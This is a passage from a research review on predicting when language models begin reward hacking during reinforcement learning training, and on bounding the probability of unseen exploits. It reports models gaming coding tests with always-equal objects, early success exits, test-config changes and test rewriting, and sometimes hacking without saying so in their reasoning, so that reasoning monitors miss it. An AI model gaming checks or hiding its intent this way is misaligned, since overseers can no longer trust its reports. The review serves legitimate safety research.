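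The choice of threshold also affects how onset times cluster. In *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026), the onset times of 29 runs formed two groups when onset meant 99% accuracy, but only one when it meant 95%. The second group was an artefact of accuracy fluctuating just below 99%. Timing doesn't always cluster tightly, either. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports a precursor that appeared at step 1,000 with one seed and at step 13,500 with another, at the same learning rate.

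### A long plateau in reinforcement learning

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, found a similar plateau when training a language model with reinforcement learning. The model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had to write programs in a puzzle language that the researchers had invented, so it couldn't have seen solutions before. It solved none of the test puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. Training with GRPO and a reward only for passing every test did not improve the model, because no attempt received a reward.

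The researchers then rewarded the model for the share of tests it passed. This stopped helping after about 100 steps, when the model still produced almost no complete solutions, but it gave the model a better starting point. When they switched back to the all-or-nothing reward, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

The curve could stay flat even after the model's first success. Each step sampled 768 rollouts, so even a success rate of 0.1% would have produced about 350 successes during the plateau. In one attempt to shorten the plateau, the researchers saved successful solutions and added them to later groups for the same puzzle, and the jump came earlier. That could only work if the model was already finding solutions, so at least part of the delay was amplification.

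Showing the model which tests it had failed and letting it continue also made the jump happen earlier, but made training less stable. Practice on other puzzles helped only when they were closely related to the target puzzles. A stage of puzzles about matching colour patterns led to near-mastery of the target puzzles, which also involved finding patterns, but a stage of equally hard puzzles about comparing numbers did not. On a harder type of puzzle, even the reward for partial success never led to a complete solution.

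Sun and colleagues saw similar jumps with other tasks and a larger model. Their experiments show that the training recipe can change the length of a plateau, but not how much that length varies by chance, because their published settings list a single seed. Repeats are expensive, since each run of 1,000 steps took 16 high-end GPUs about three days.

### How task difficulty can set the length of a plateau

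Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, derive such plateaus mathematically. Their model starts from a given state and must apply L operations in the right order, earning a reward only if the final state is correct. It can already carry out each operation, but has to learn which one comes next. If Δ is roughly its probability of getting a single step right, then its success rate is about Δ^L, and the learning signal is proportional to

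Δ^L(1 − Δ).

At Δ = 0.9, the model solves 59% of five-step problems but only 0.9% of 45-step problems. At Δ = 0.99, it solves 95% and 64%. The five-step problems therefore teach the model a skill that hardly shows in the score on the long problems until it is almost perfect. (In the full analysis, Δ is also lower for longer problems.)

Suppose training mixes several problem lengths, each R times the previous one. The plateau is the time between 99% success at one length and 1% success at the next. When R is large, its length grows as

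(L_max/η) × d^(C − 1),

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here L_max is the longest problem length, η is the learning rate, d is the number of possible states, and C measures how strongly the model's existing skill favours the right result of an operation. When R is moderate, the exponent is at most CR/(C + R) − 1. With C = 4 and R = 4, for example, it falls from 3 to 1, which would make the plateau about 10,000 times shorter if there were 100 states. The theorem applies to very large d, so these numbers only illustrate the formula.

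The plateau is long when R is large because the learning signal contains the factor 1 − Δ. By the time the longer problems start to give a useful signal, the model has almost mastered the shorter ones and can learn little more from them. Once success on the longer problems reaches 1%, it rises to 99% comparatively quickly.

The proof follows the average update, so every run from the same starting point would jump at the same step, as with the exact gradients used by Mei and colleagues.

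Huang and colleagues also trained language models on multiplication. When the number of digits increased in small increments, the models learned one length after another. With larger gaps, success on the longest numbers in the training mixture stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps. This supports the predicted effect of gaps, but the plateau didn't end within the run, so the result can't be used to test the formula for plateau length.

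### What carries over to exploits

An exploit differs from most of these skills because reinforcement learning, unlike supervised learning, can't directly push the policy towards something it has never sampled. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied a search task that their model never solved at first. Methods meant to improve exploration or give more detailed rewards all failed, but the model eventually solved the task after easier versions of it were added.

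A build-up towards an undiscovered exploit would therefore have to come from training on something else, such as milder exploits or ordinary work with files and tests. If Huang and colleagues' analysis applies, a series of exploits that each require only slightly more skill than the last would shorten the wait for the most serious one. An isolated exploit would have no such series leading up to it, and its discovery could be a matter of chance.

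The sources of variation also differ, because repeats of a reinforcement learning run usually begin with the same trained model. This removes the differences in starting weights that mattered so much in Barak and colleagues' work. In *WinDOM* (2026), three GRPO runs from an identical checkpoint differed only in their prompts and sampling, and their final accuracy on each test varied by less than one percentage point. But *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) describes two runs with nearly identical training rewards, one of which did far worse on new problems. Runs with similar average scores may therefore have learned different behaviour, and may discover an exploit at different times.

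Discovery and onset also need separate dates. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested several algorithms on DeepSea, a game in which the reward is hard to find. In one difficult version, an algorithm found the reward in 12 of 15 runs, but its success rate was zero by the end of training. Even when amplification follows discovery, it can hide how much the timing depends on chance. If the wait for discovery has a constant hazard and a mean of 39 steps, and amplification then always takes 100 steps, the standard deviation of the onset date is only 28% of its mean. The onset dates would look like the result of a gradual build-up, even though discovery was pure chance. Researchers who plant an exploit can avoid this problem by recording when the first rewarded sample occurs.

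For rare exploits, the main obstacle is the number of runs needed. If 23% of runs discover the exploit within 1,000 steps, as in the one-in-a-million example, it takes about 220 runs to collect 50 discovery times. Runs at the scale used by Sun and colleagues would take about 250,000 GPU-hours in total. With Prime Intellect's small model, 220 runs of 100 steps would cost about $140, but the exploit would have to be more common to be discovered as often in these shorter runs.

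## Signals measured before hacking becomes common

If hacking follows a gradual build-up, something in the model should change before the hack rate jumps, even while the reward curve looks normal. Researchers have looked for such changes by questioning models during training, reading their internal activity, estimating the probability of hacks too rare to observe, and watching for failed attempts. Some of these signals rise well before hacking becomes common, but there is much less evidence that any rise before the model discovers the exploit.

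### Asking the model about hacked solutions

Beigi and colleagues provide the best evidence that warning signs can precede the onset of reward hacking. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming tasks whose tests had three known weaknesses. An incorrect solution could pass by returning an object that counts as equal to everything, exiting early with a success status code, or changing the testing tool's configuration so that failures counted as passes.

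Throughout training, the researchers showed the model the same tasks, each with a solution that passed the flawed tests without doing the task. They asked the model whether the solution was correct, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and whether some concrete mechanism could let the solution pass anyway. The model didn't see any test results. Two other language models graded its answers from 0 to 5, and a grade of 4 or 5 counted as showing the ability being measured.

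Beigi and colleagues also looked for each ability in the model's *activations*, the internal numbers it computes while reading a question. The table gives the approximate step at which each ability emerged, which for the answers means crossing a 25% threshold.

| Ability | In the model's answers | In its activations |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a solution is correct | 27 | 22 |
| Predicting whether the tests would accept it | 47 | 43 |
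| Explaining how the exploit works | 103 | 96 |

Sustained hacking, in at least 25% of rollouts, began near step 164, about 60 steps after the last and most specific of the three abilities appeared.

The model's written reasoning was less informative than its answers to direct questions. In about a third of the cases where those answers showed that the model could explain an exploit, its reasoning did not include the explanation.

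The activations also seem to help cause the hacking. When Beigi and colleagues removed the activation directions for the three abilities, the hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, while ordinary coding accuracy fell only from 61% to 59%. But they found those directions using labelled examples from step 200, after onset, and applied them to earlier checkpoints. Someone monitoring a new run at step 96 would need a detector from a previous run in which the model had already learned to hack.

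### A forecast for quiet checkpoints

To forecast onset, Beigi and colleagues combined the three abilities into one score, the share of hacked solutions on which the model showed all three. When the score was 15%, onset was more than 60 steps away. On average, the score crossed 35% near step 124, about 40 steps before onset. Once it reached 55%, onset followed within about 20 steps.

Any two quantities that rise during training will appear to predict each other. To control for this, Beigi and colleagues took 200 checkpoints from before onset and compared the ones that had similar current hack rates with each other. The table shows their average hack rate 20 steps later.

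| Current hack rate | Low score | Middle score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| 5% to 15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15% to 30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

Checkpoints that hardly hacked but had a high score went on to hack more than checkpoints that already hacked in 15% to 30% of rollouts but had a low score. The exact percentages are uncertain, because the 200 checkpoints are split into nine groups averaging about 22 each, and neighbouring checkpoints from the same run resemble each other. But the order is the same in every row, which is evidence that the score is more than a delayed measure of the hack rate.

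The same score can correspond to different hack rates in different models. In a comparison of model families, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B had the highest score, 82%, but ended training with a hack rate of 48%, the lowest of the instruction-tuned models. A forecast calibrated on the others would have overestimated how much it hacked.

The forecast also assumes that the reward still has a flaw to exploit. Beigi and colleagues copied the model at step 180, when it hacked in about 40% of rollouts, and continued training the copy on the true reward. Hacking fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, while the score stayed near 73%. In the table, a score that high with so little hacking would indicate a sharp rise in hacking, but none came while the reward was sound. The score therefore measures what the model understands about exploiting tests, which is only one condition for hacking.

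### Dominance or discovery

The 40 steps of warning are measured back from the point when a quarter of rollouts hack, but the policy had found an exploit long before that point. In one example the paper tracks through training, the model already uses the equal-to-everything object at step 40 and describes the hacked solution as correct in its reasoning. By then, only the ability to judge correctness had crossed its threshold, and a model could learn that ability from honest coding practice. The abilities related to the tests and their flaws crossed their thresholds after the model had started using the exploit.

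A rough calculation also suggests that the combined score crossed 35% after the policy had discovered the exploit. At checkpoints with high scores but little hacking, the hack rate rose from under 5% to 37% in 20 steps. If it started at 5% and followed a logistic curve at that speed, about 0.3% of rollouts were already hacks 40 steps before onset. With 256 rollouts per step, that is about two hacks every three steps. If it started at 2%, the figure is about 0.04%, or one hack every ten steps.

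A warning at that point could still be useful. A developer who read 100 rollouts at step 124 would most likely find no hacks, but the score would show that hacking was about to spread. However, if an exploit takes thousands of steps to find and a few dozen to amplify, a signal that starts after discovery would be available only during those last few dozen steps.

Beigi and colleagues also switched the copy back to the flawed tests after 80 steps on the true reward. Hacking reached 25% again in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. They link this rebound to the score, which had stayed high throughout. But the second climb started from a hack rate of 3%, far above that of a new model, and in the original training, quiet checkpoints with high scores climbed at least as fast from a similar level. The rebound may therefore have been fast mainly because the exploit was still much more common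 after 80 steps on the true reward than it had been at the start of the original training.

An experiment by Beigi and colleagues comes closer to a warning about a different exploit. They took the same step-180 model and fixed two of the three weaknesses in the tests. Hacking shifted to whichever exploit still worked, and the model's ability to explain that exploit rose 12 to 17 steps before its use of the exploit did. Even here, the model already hacked often, and the researchers knew all three exploits in advance.

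### Estimating the probability of a hack that hardly ever happens

A more direct approach is to measure the exploit's sampling probability p while it is still tiny. Ordinary sampling is too slow for this, but *importance sampling* speeds it up by drawing attempts from a different distribution, in which the rare event is common, and weighting each one to correct for the change. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) applied the method to single output tokens by choosing inputs likely to trigger them. EleutherAI applied it to reward hacking, where the rare event is a whole program that exploits its tests.

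Its method assumes that a model usually reasons its way to an exploit before writing one. Suppose another source supplies the opening words y of the reasoning, with probability q(y), and the model under study continues from there. If the model itself would have written that opening with probability p(y), the estimated chance of a hack from m attempts is

(1/m) × Σ Eᵢ × p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ),

where Eᵢ is 1 if attempt i produces a hack and 0 otherwise.

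If the model would write a particular opening once in a million attempts, and that opening leads to a hack half the time, ordinary sampling would need about two million attempts to find one such hack. If the other source writes the opening in one attempt out of ten, 1,000 attempts will produce about 50 hacks. Weighting each hack by 0.000001/0.1, or 0.00001, and dividing the total by 1,000 gives an estimate of one in two million, which matches the model's true rate.

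The method's estimates are right on average, but nearly all of them are too low when the other source rarely produces the most common route to a hack. Suppose the model also has an innocent-looking opening that it writes once in 1,000 attempts and that ends in a hack one time in ten, so the true probability of a hack is about one in 10,000. If the other source writes this opening only once in ten million attempts, a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly miss it, and the estimate will be 200 times too low. If the opening does appear and leads to a hack, that attempt will get a weight of 10,000 and push the estimate up to 10, which is impossible for a probability.

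The source of openings therefore matters a great deal. EleutherAI's choice, which it calls *reasoning interpolation*, works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on coding problems paired with exploits, leaving out any reasoning. This copy is the *donor*.
2. Let the donor solve problems with reasoning switched on. In about 34% of cases it still produced a working exploit, usually after reasoning about how to fool the tests.
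3. Cut off the first few words of that reasoning and have the original model continue from them.
4. Count the resulting hacks and weight each by how likely the original model was to write those opening words, relative to the donor.

Since the donor is a close relative of the original model and its reasoning was never trained directly, its openings should be fairly probable under the original model. At the first checkpoint, the donor's five-word openings had an average log-probability of −15.8 under that model, compared with −28.8 for openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. With natural logarithms, that gap is a factor of about 400,000 in probability. The donor's openings also led to exploits 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.5% for Claude's.

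### Poor estimates and a useful trend

EleutherAI compared these estimates with the hack rates it measured in GPT-OSS 20B, which it was fine-tuning on other types of exploit. It ran 64 attempts per problem, except at the last few checkpoints, where hacks were common and it ran three. All figures are per million attempts.

| Checkpoint | Estimated hacks | Measured hacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 290 |
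| 6 | 50 | 3,000 |
| 15 | 0.05 | 4,500 |
| 25 | 310 | 11,000 |
| 44 | 12,000 | 66,000 |
| 76 | 1,400,000 | 350,000 |
| 100 | 1,100,000 | 440,000 |
| 228 | 1,100,000 | 610,000 |

The early estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude, and some later ones implied a hacking rate above 100%. Between checkpoints 6 and 15, the estimate fell a thousandfold while the measured rate rose by half. By the time the estimates were close to the true rate, ordinary sampling could already find the hacks. A low estimate is therefore no evidence that a run is safe, because the method can miss most of the probability of hacking.

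EleutherAI had more success using the slope of its early estimates. It examined eight types of exploit in the model trained on exploits and in a comparison model trained on ordinary data. The hack rate eventually passed 10% in six of these 16 cases, and EleutherAI used the slope to predict which six. It scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen case that passed 10% ranks above a randomly chosen case that didn't. The AUC was 0.90 after two checkpoints and 1.00 after three. With openings from an unrelated donor, the AUC was 0.82 after three checkpoints, and with Claude's openings it was 0.52, about the same as guessing.

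However, most of the task was easy, because eight of the ten negative cases came from the model that had never trained on exploits. Someone who knew only which model had trained on exploits could have given all eight of that model's cases one score and the other model's eight cases a lower one. This would order 48 of the 60 positive-negative pairs correctly and tie the other 12, for an AUC of 0.90, and the method's result after two checkpoints is no better.

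The perfect score after three checkpoints is slightly more informative, because the slopes also ranked the two types that stayed rare below the six that became common in the same model. That ranking would occur by chance once in 28 times. The result is encouraging, but EleutherAI acknowledges that two such cases are too few for a firm conclusion.

The larger problem is that EleutherAI used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, so the model could learn to hack without first discovering an exploit. That discovery is the chance event whose predictability is in dispute.

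The experiment is still relevant to the case where p rises. The exploits in the test weren't in the fine-tuning data, yet their measured probability rose from 0.03% to 61% as the model learned related ones. The same might happen in a reinforcement learning run in which the policy is already exploiting milder flaws, and the trend in such estimates might then help to forecast a more serious exploit. Nobody has shown this in reinforcement learning, and an isolated exploit with a constant p would have no trend.

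### Early hacks without any plan to hack

The underestimates probably occur because EleutherAI's openings steer the model towards deliberate cheating, whereas most early hacks came with no reasoning about exploits. Even at checkpoint 44, when the reasoning in most hacks contained a word such as "exploit" or "cheat", that word typically appeared about 41% of the way through the reasoning. An opening that mentions cheating from the first line therefore misses the usual way early hacks happened, as in the example with two openings.

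This fits what Beigi and colleagues observed. At step 40, 82% of the model's reasoning about hacked solutions presented them as correct. By step 200 that share had fallen to 14%, and 74% acknowledged that the solution failed the task. In both studies, reasoning that recognizes the hack became common only after the first hacks, so a monitor that searches for intent would tend to miss them.

Golechha and colleagues tracked how often their models' reasoning mentioned hacking. In experiments that combined training documents about the exploits with descriptions in the prompt, these mentions rose along with hacking in OLMo 7B and both GPT-OSS models, but OLMo 32B learned to hack without mentioning it. Penalizing a model for moving too far from its starting point made hacking without mentioning it more likely. The reasoning then described an honest solution while the code contained a hack.

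Monitors that read reasoning also did poorly on the judge preferences that Wang and colleagues planted. Two such monitors, one of which could also see the scores, each raised no alarm in three of the six runs with hacking. An AI agent that could search the training logs found hacking in all six and dated its onset to within 20 steps on average, but it did this after the fact, by comparing early outputs with late ones.

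### Failed attempts before successful hacking

If a policy tries an exploit and fails, those attempts can be visible before the exploit earns any reward. Wu and Tang (2026) observed this in *From Rebound to Remedy*, where models could rewrite their own tests. Both of their models, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B, followed the same sequence with all five random seeds. They tried to rewrite the tests and failed from the first step, switched to honest attempts at about step 10, and began rewriting the tests successfully at about step 25.

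Counting attempted rewrites would have given about 25 steps of warning before successful hacking began to dominate. This is probably the best example of a signal that can come before discovery, since a failed attempt earns no reward from the tests but still shows which kind of exploit the policy is likely to try. However, attempts fell during the retreat, so someone extrapolating the trend from step 15 would have wrongly concluded that the problem was going away.

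Hacking came back because a program earned 0.5 points for compiling and another 3 for passing every test, but the models could solve few of the medium and hard problems honestly. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept finding honest solutions and never returned to hacking, while Llama, which solved fewer, did. Wu and Tang then limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, trying caps from 50 down to 10 out of 256 rollouts. Lower caps shortened the retreat from hacking and made successful hacking start earlier in both models. A forecaster who had seen the early attempts could therefore have used the honest success rate to judge how likely hacking was to return.

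Wu and Tang also looked for an internal signal they could find without examples of reward hacking in code. They wrote 80 pairs of everyday sentences that differed only in whether the speaker takes an illegitimate shortcut, such as closing support tickets without fixing the problem. They then took the average difference between the model's activations for the two kinds of sentence as a "shortcut" direction. Scores along this direction separated hacked rollouts from others with an AUC of 0.97, while directions for features such as wordiness and formality did little better than chance.

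A detector built from everyday sentences could in principle recognize an exploit that nobody has listed. But in these runs, the average shortcut score rose with the hack rate, not before it. The score is evidence that hacking is spreading, like the reward variance that peaked at take-off in Prime Intellect's experiments. Similar directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated followed the hack rate less closely.

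### What each signal needs

These signals differ in how much a developer has to know before training starts.

| Signal | What it needs | When it rose |
|---|---|---|
| Answers about hacked solutions | Solutions that use known exploits | About 40 steps before onset, but after the exploit was in use |
| Activations linked to the three abilities | Labelled examples from a model that already hacks | A few steps before the answers |
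| Trend in importance-sampling estimates | Examples of each exploit, to train the donor | Early in fine-tuning, untested in reinforcement learning |
| Failed attempts | A way to recognize the kind of exploit | About 25 steps before successful hacking dominated |
| Shortcut direction | Sentences about shortcuts, but no exploits | Together with hacking |

The first three work on an exploit that nobody has thought of only if they transfer from known exploits. There is some evidence that they might. When Beigi and colleagues tested their activation detectors on kinds of exploit left out of the training data, the AUC was still between 0.81 and 0.86. But those exploits were all ways to fool the same testing tool, and EleutherAI's unrelated exploits were likewise all flaws in the grading of short programs.

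Showing that a signal transfers to a new exploit also wouldn't settle whether it rises before the policy discovers that exploit. A test would have to record the first rewarded hack in each run and check whether the signal had risen beforehand. It would also need runs of the same recipe in which the policy never found the exploit, to avoid the mistake Boettiger and Hastings identified in studies of collapsed populations.

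## Statistics: what can be said about an exploit that has not been seen

A developer who has no example of an exploit can still sample the model many times before training and check whether any rollout contains one. If none does, the developer can calculate an upper bound on how common exploits are. This bound offers much less reassurance than it seems to, because a training run draws so many rollouts that even a very rare exploit could appear.

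### The rule of three

Suppose a developer samples m rollouts from the starting policy and finds no exploit. If each rollout independently contains one with probability p, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)^m. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^m = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/m) ≈ −ln(0.05)/m ≈ 3/m.

If m independent samples contain no exploits, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability p of an exploit per sample is about 3/m. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If p were any higher, there would be a less than 5% chance of seeing no exploits in m samples. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) gives the general bound as −ln(α)/m for a confidence level of 1 − α, so the 99% bound is about 4.6/m. The rule is common in medicine, where a trial may end before any patient has had a rare side effect. *Confidence intervals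 for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the warning that zero observed events don't imply zero risk.

The table applies the rule to a run of 256,000 rollouts, or 1,000 steps of 256, and sets p equal to its upper bound.

| Clean samples before training | Upper bound on p | Expected occurrences in the run | Chance of at least one |
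|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0003 | 77 | almost 100% |
| 256,000 | 0.000012 | 3 | 95% |
| 2,560,000 | 0.0000012 | 0.3 | 26% |
| 15,000,000 | 0.0000002 | 0.05 | 5% |

After 10,000 clean samples, the exploit could still occur about 77 times during the run. Even if the developer tests as many samples as the run contains and finds them all clean, it could still occur three times. To limit the chance of any occurrence to 5%, the developer needs about 15 million clean samples, roughly 60 times the size of the run.

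This ratio is the same for a run of any size. For a run of R rollouts, the developer wants (1 − p)^R to be 0.95, while the clean sample sets (1 − p)^m to 0.05. Taking logarithms and dividing gives

m/R = ln(0.05)/ln(0.95) ≈ 58.4.

The ratio is so high partly because the developer wants 95% confidence that the chance of an occurrence is below 5%, which combines two 5% margins. A Bayesian calculation merges them into one. If every value of p from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand, the chance of an occurrence in the run is about R/(m + R), so a clean sample 19 times the size of the run is enough to bring it down to 5%. With the *Jeffreys prior*, which gives more weight to values near 0 and 1, about 9 times is enough. The choice of prior alone can therefore double the required sample.

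The prior also matters when researchers want a single estimate instead of a bound. Lyu and colleagues estimated how often their models produced each trick from 16 samples on each of 250 problems, using Jeffreys smoothing. This adds half an occurrence to the count and one to the sample size, so a trick that never appeared in those 4,000 samples gets an estimated rate of about 0.000125. At that rate, the trick would occur almost ten times in a run of 76,800 rollouts, the size they used. But the estimate for an unseen trick depends only on the formula and the sample size, so ten times as many samples without the trick would make it about ten times smaller.

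### Four assumptions behind the bound

The rule of three assumes that p stays constant, so a bound on the starting policy does not apply to the policy 500 steps later. Suppose p starts at the upper bound from 15 million clean samples and doubles every 100 steps, as in the earlier example of a drifting probability. The expected number of occurrences in the run is then about 7.6, compared with 0.05 if p stays constant, and discovery is practically certain.

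The bound also holds only if the developer recognizes every exploit. A detector that catches only half of them doubles the bound to 6/m. If it misses one kind entirely, a clean sample gives no bound for that kind.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) allowed for imperfect detection in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which forecast that no new type of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of GPT-5.4's ChatGPT responses. They assumed that there were at most ten new types and that their audit would find any type that appeared at least ten times in the sample of about 700,000 responses. A type with a true rate of 0.00286% would appear 20 times on average and has only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The chance of missing at least one of ten such types is therefore at most 5%.

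The audit found no new type. The rule of three would have given a bound of 0.00043%, so these allowances raised it nearly sevenfold. Even the higher bound holds only if the audit never misses a type that appears ten times, and the evidence for that is limited. Williams and colleagues showed that an audit would have caught one earlier misbehaviour, but that misbehaviour was fairly common.

Test tasks must match training tasks as well, including the software around them. Williams and colleagues also predicted how often GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of this 21-fold error to differences between their simulation and the real product. If a test environment made an exploit 21 times rarer than it is in training, the clean sample would have to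 be about 1,200 times the size of the run instead of 60 times.

Small differences in wording can matter even more. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimated the chance of a harmful answer to 309 questions and to 25 rewordings of each. For one question to Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimate rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 with the worst rewording. The first figure may be too low, because the method used, importance sampling, can miss common ways of producing a rare output. But ordinary sampling confirmed that the riskiest rewordings produced harmful answers more often.

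Finally, the samples must be independent. Suppose the 10,000 clean rollouts consist of 100 attempts at each of 100 tasks, and the exploit works only on some tasks. The rule of three then applies to tasks instead of rollouts. The policy could hack every time on up to 3% of training tasks, so p could be as high as 0.03, a hundred times the bound for independent samples. The same problem arises in tests of self-driving cars, where one decision affects the next. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, call independence there "only approximate, at best".

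### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

The rule of three uses only the fact that nothing happened. If a developer can measure how close each query comes to producing a bad output, the same number of queries contains much more information. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such measurements to forecast failures in deployments far larger than the test set:

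1. For each of m test queries, measure its *elicitation probability*, the chance that one sampled output shows the behaviour.
2. Convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, estimate S, the share of all queries that would score higher, and fit the line ln S = aψ + b, where a is negative.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. Converting this back into a probability gives the forecast for the riskiest of n queries.

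The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. The line fits the shape called the Gumbel distribution.

Suppose the riskiest 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 10^−6, and the riskiest 0.1% at least 10^−4. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, and on a straight-line extrapolation it shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase in queries. The riskiest query in 10,000 would then have a probability of about 10^−2.7, or 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%. Researchers could therefore predict bad output in a large deployment from a test of 1,000 queries that produced none.

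Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. The forecasts missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for a method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. They were too low 34% of the time but within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so a forecast of this kind is usually informative. However, if the average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, which means that a forecast is occasionally almost worthless.

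In most of these tests, the behaviour was one specific text, whose probability the researchers could compute directly. In a smaller test, any output containing a key term counted, and they measured elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling. The average error was just 0.17 orders of magnitude, but with 100 to 500 samples per query they could measure only fairly common behaviour, which leaves less room for large errors.

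Later work has tried to improve the measurements that go into the forecast. Angell and colleagues estimate elicitation probabilities with importance sampling, drawing outputs from a copy of the model that they steer towards harmful answers. This needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. They used 30% of their reworded questions to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the prediction was accurate. However, they extrapolated much less far than Jones and colleagues did, and rewordings of the same question presumably appeared on both sides of the random split. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also suggests using its own probability estimates in the forecast.

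Better measurements can't fix a test set that lacks the most dangerous kind of query. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low with all eleven models they tested.

They also built a case in which the cause of the error is clear. A model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were specially optimized attacks. A test set of 44 prompts contains no attacks 87% of the time, while a deployment of 891 prompts contains at least one 94% of the time. When the test set contains no attacks, the fitted line describes only the ordinary prompts. A loophole in one out of 300 training tasks would cause the same error.

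### When the policy is in training

A developer would apply this method to exploits by treating each training task as a query and the chance of a hack on that task as its elicitation probability. The extrapolation would be modest, because a run of 1,000 steps with 32 tasks per step draws 32,000 tasks, 32 times as many as a test set of 1,000 tasks.

The harder problem is that training changes the model, whereas Jones and colleagues forecast how a fixed model behaves as it receives more queries. Each update can shift or bend the fitted line. Schwarzer and Niekum showed how easily this can happen by fine-tuning a small model to make its tail straighter. In one example, the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low before training and within 0.3 orders after 200 steps, although the model as a whole had barely changed. In another experiment, training without safeguards made the forecast more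 accurate but raised the highest chance of leaking the password from about 11% to over 50%. Training on a coding reward does not aim to straighten the tail, so nobody can assume that it would leave the tail unchanged or move it in a convenient direction.

Once the policy discovers an exploit, amplification makes the probabilities measured before training obsolete. This is consistent with Deng and colleagues' finding that the starting hack rate doesn't determine onset. Extrapolation from the starting policy can at best forecast discovery while the policy hardly changes. A developer could refit the line at every checkpoint and track how it moves, but the line would then be another precursor that needs testing.

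The method also requires a description of the behaviour and at least ten tasks on which its probability is measurably above zero. Neither is available for an exploit that nobody has thought of.

### Exploits of an unknown kind

Ecologists face a similar problem when they want to know how many animals in a forest belong to species they haven't yet seen. Under the *Good–Turing estimate*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is about f₁/n, where n is the number of animals sampled and f₁ is the number of species that appeared exactly once.

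The reason is short. A species with probability pᵢ appears exactly once with probability n pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1). Summing over all species and dividing by n gives the expected value of f₁/n:

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1).

The average chance that the next animal belongs to an unseen species is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^n, which is almost the same. Estimating this chance doesn't require knowing how many species there are or how common each one is.

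Böhme applied the estimate to *fuzzing*, which means testing software with many automatically generated inputs, in *STADS* (2018). He treated each path through the program as a species. After 12 hours of testing an image library, 447 paths had occurred exactly once among 63.6 million inputs, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, it was about 0.8 in a million. Since no input had crashed the program and any crash would have counted as a new species, these figures were also estimated upper limits on the chance of the next input causing a crash.

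A developer could sort rollouts by solution method in the same way. If 12 methods appeared exactly once among 100,000 rollouts, the chance that the next rollout uses a new method would be about 12 in 100,000. An exploit of an unseen kind would count as a new method, unless the developer grouped it with an honest method it resembles.

The Good–Turing estimate depends heavily on how rollouts are sorted into kinds. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which uses the estimate to measure how well test data cover the situations a deployed model will meet, stresses that users must first choose categories that matter for reliability. If every distinct text counts as its own kind, almost every rollout is new and the estimate is close to 100%. If the only kinds are "honest" and "exploit", no kind appears exactly once in a sample without exploits, so the estimate is zero, although the rule of three still allows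 an exploit probability of up to 3/n.

The estimate is also too imprecise for very rare events. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee, valid for any distribution, that with probability 1 − γ the error is at most

1/n + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/n).

With 256,000 rollouts and 95% confidence, the estimate is guaranteed to be within about one percentage point, or 2,560 rollouts, of the true value. Guaranteeing an error below one in a million would take about 26 trillion rollouts. The estimate is often much more accurate in practice, but the guarantee is too loose to support a claim about an exploit with a one-in-a-million probability.

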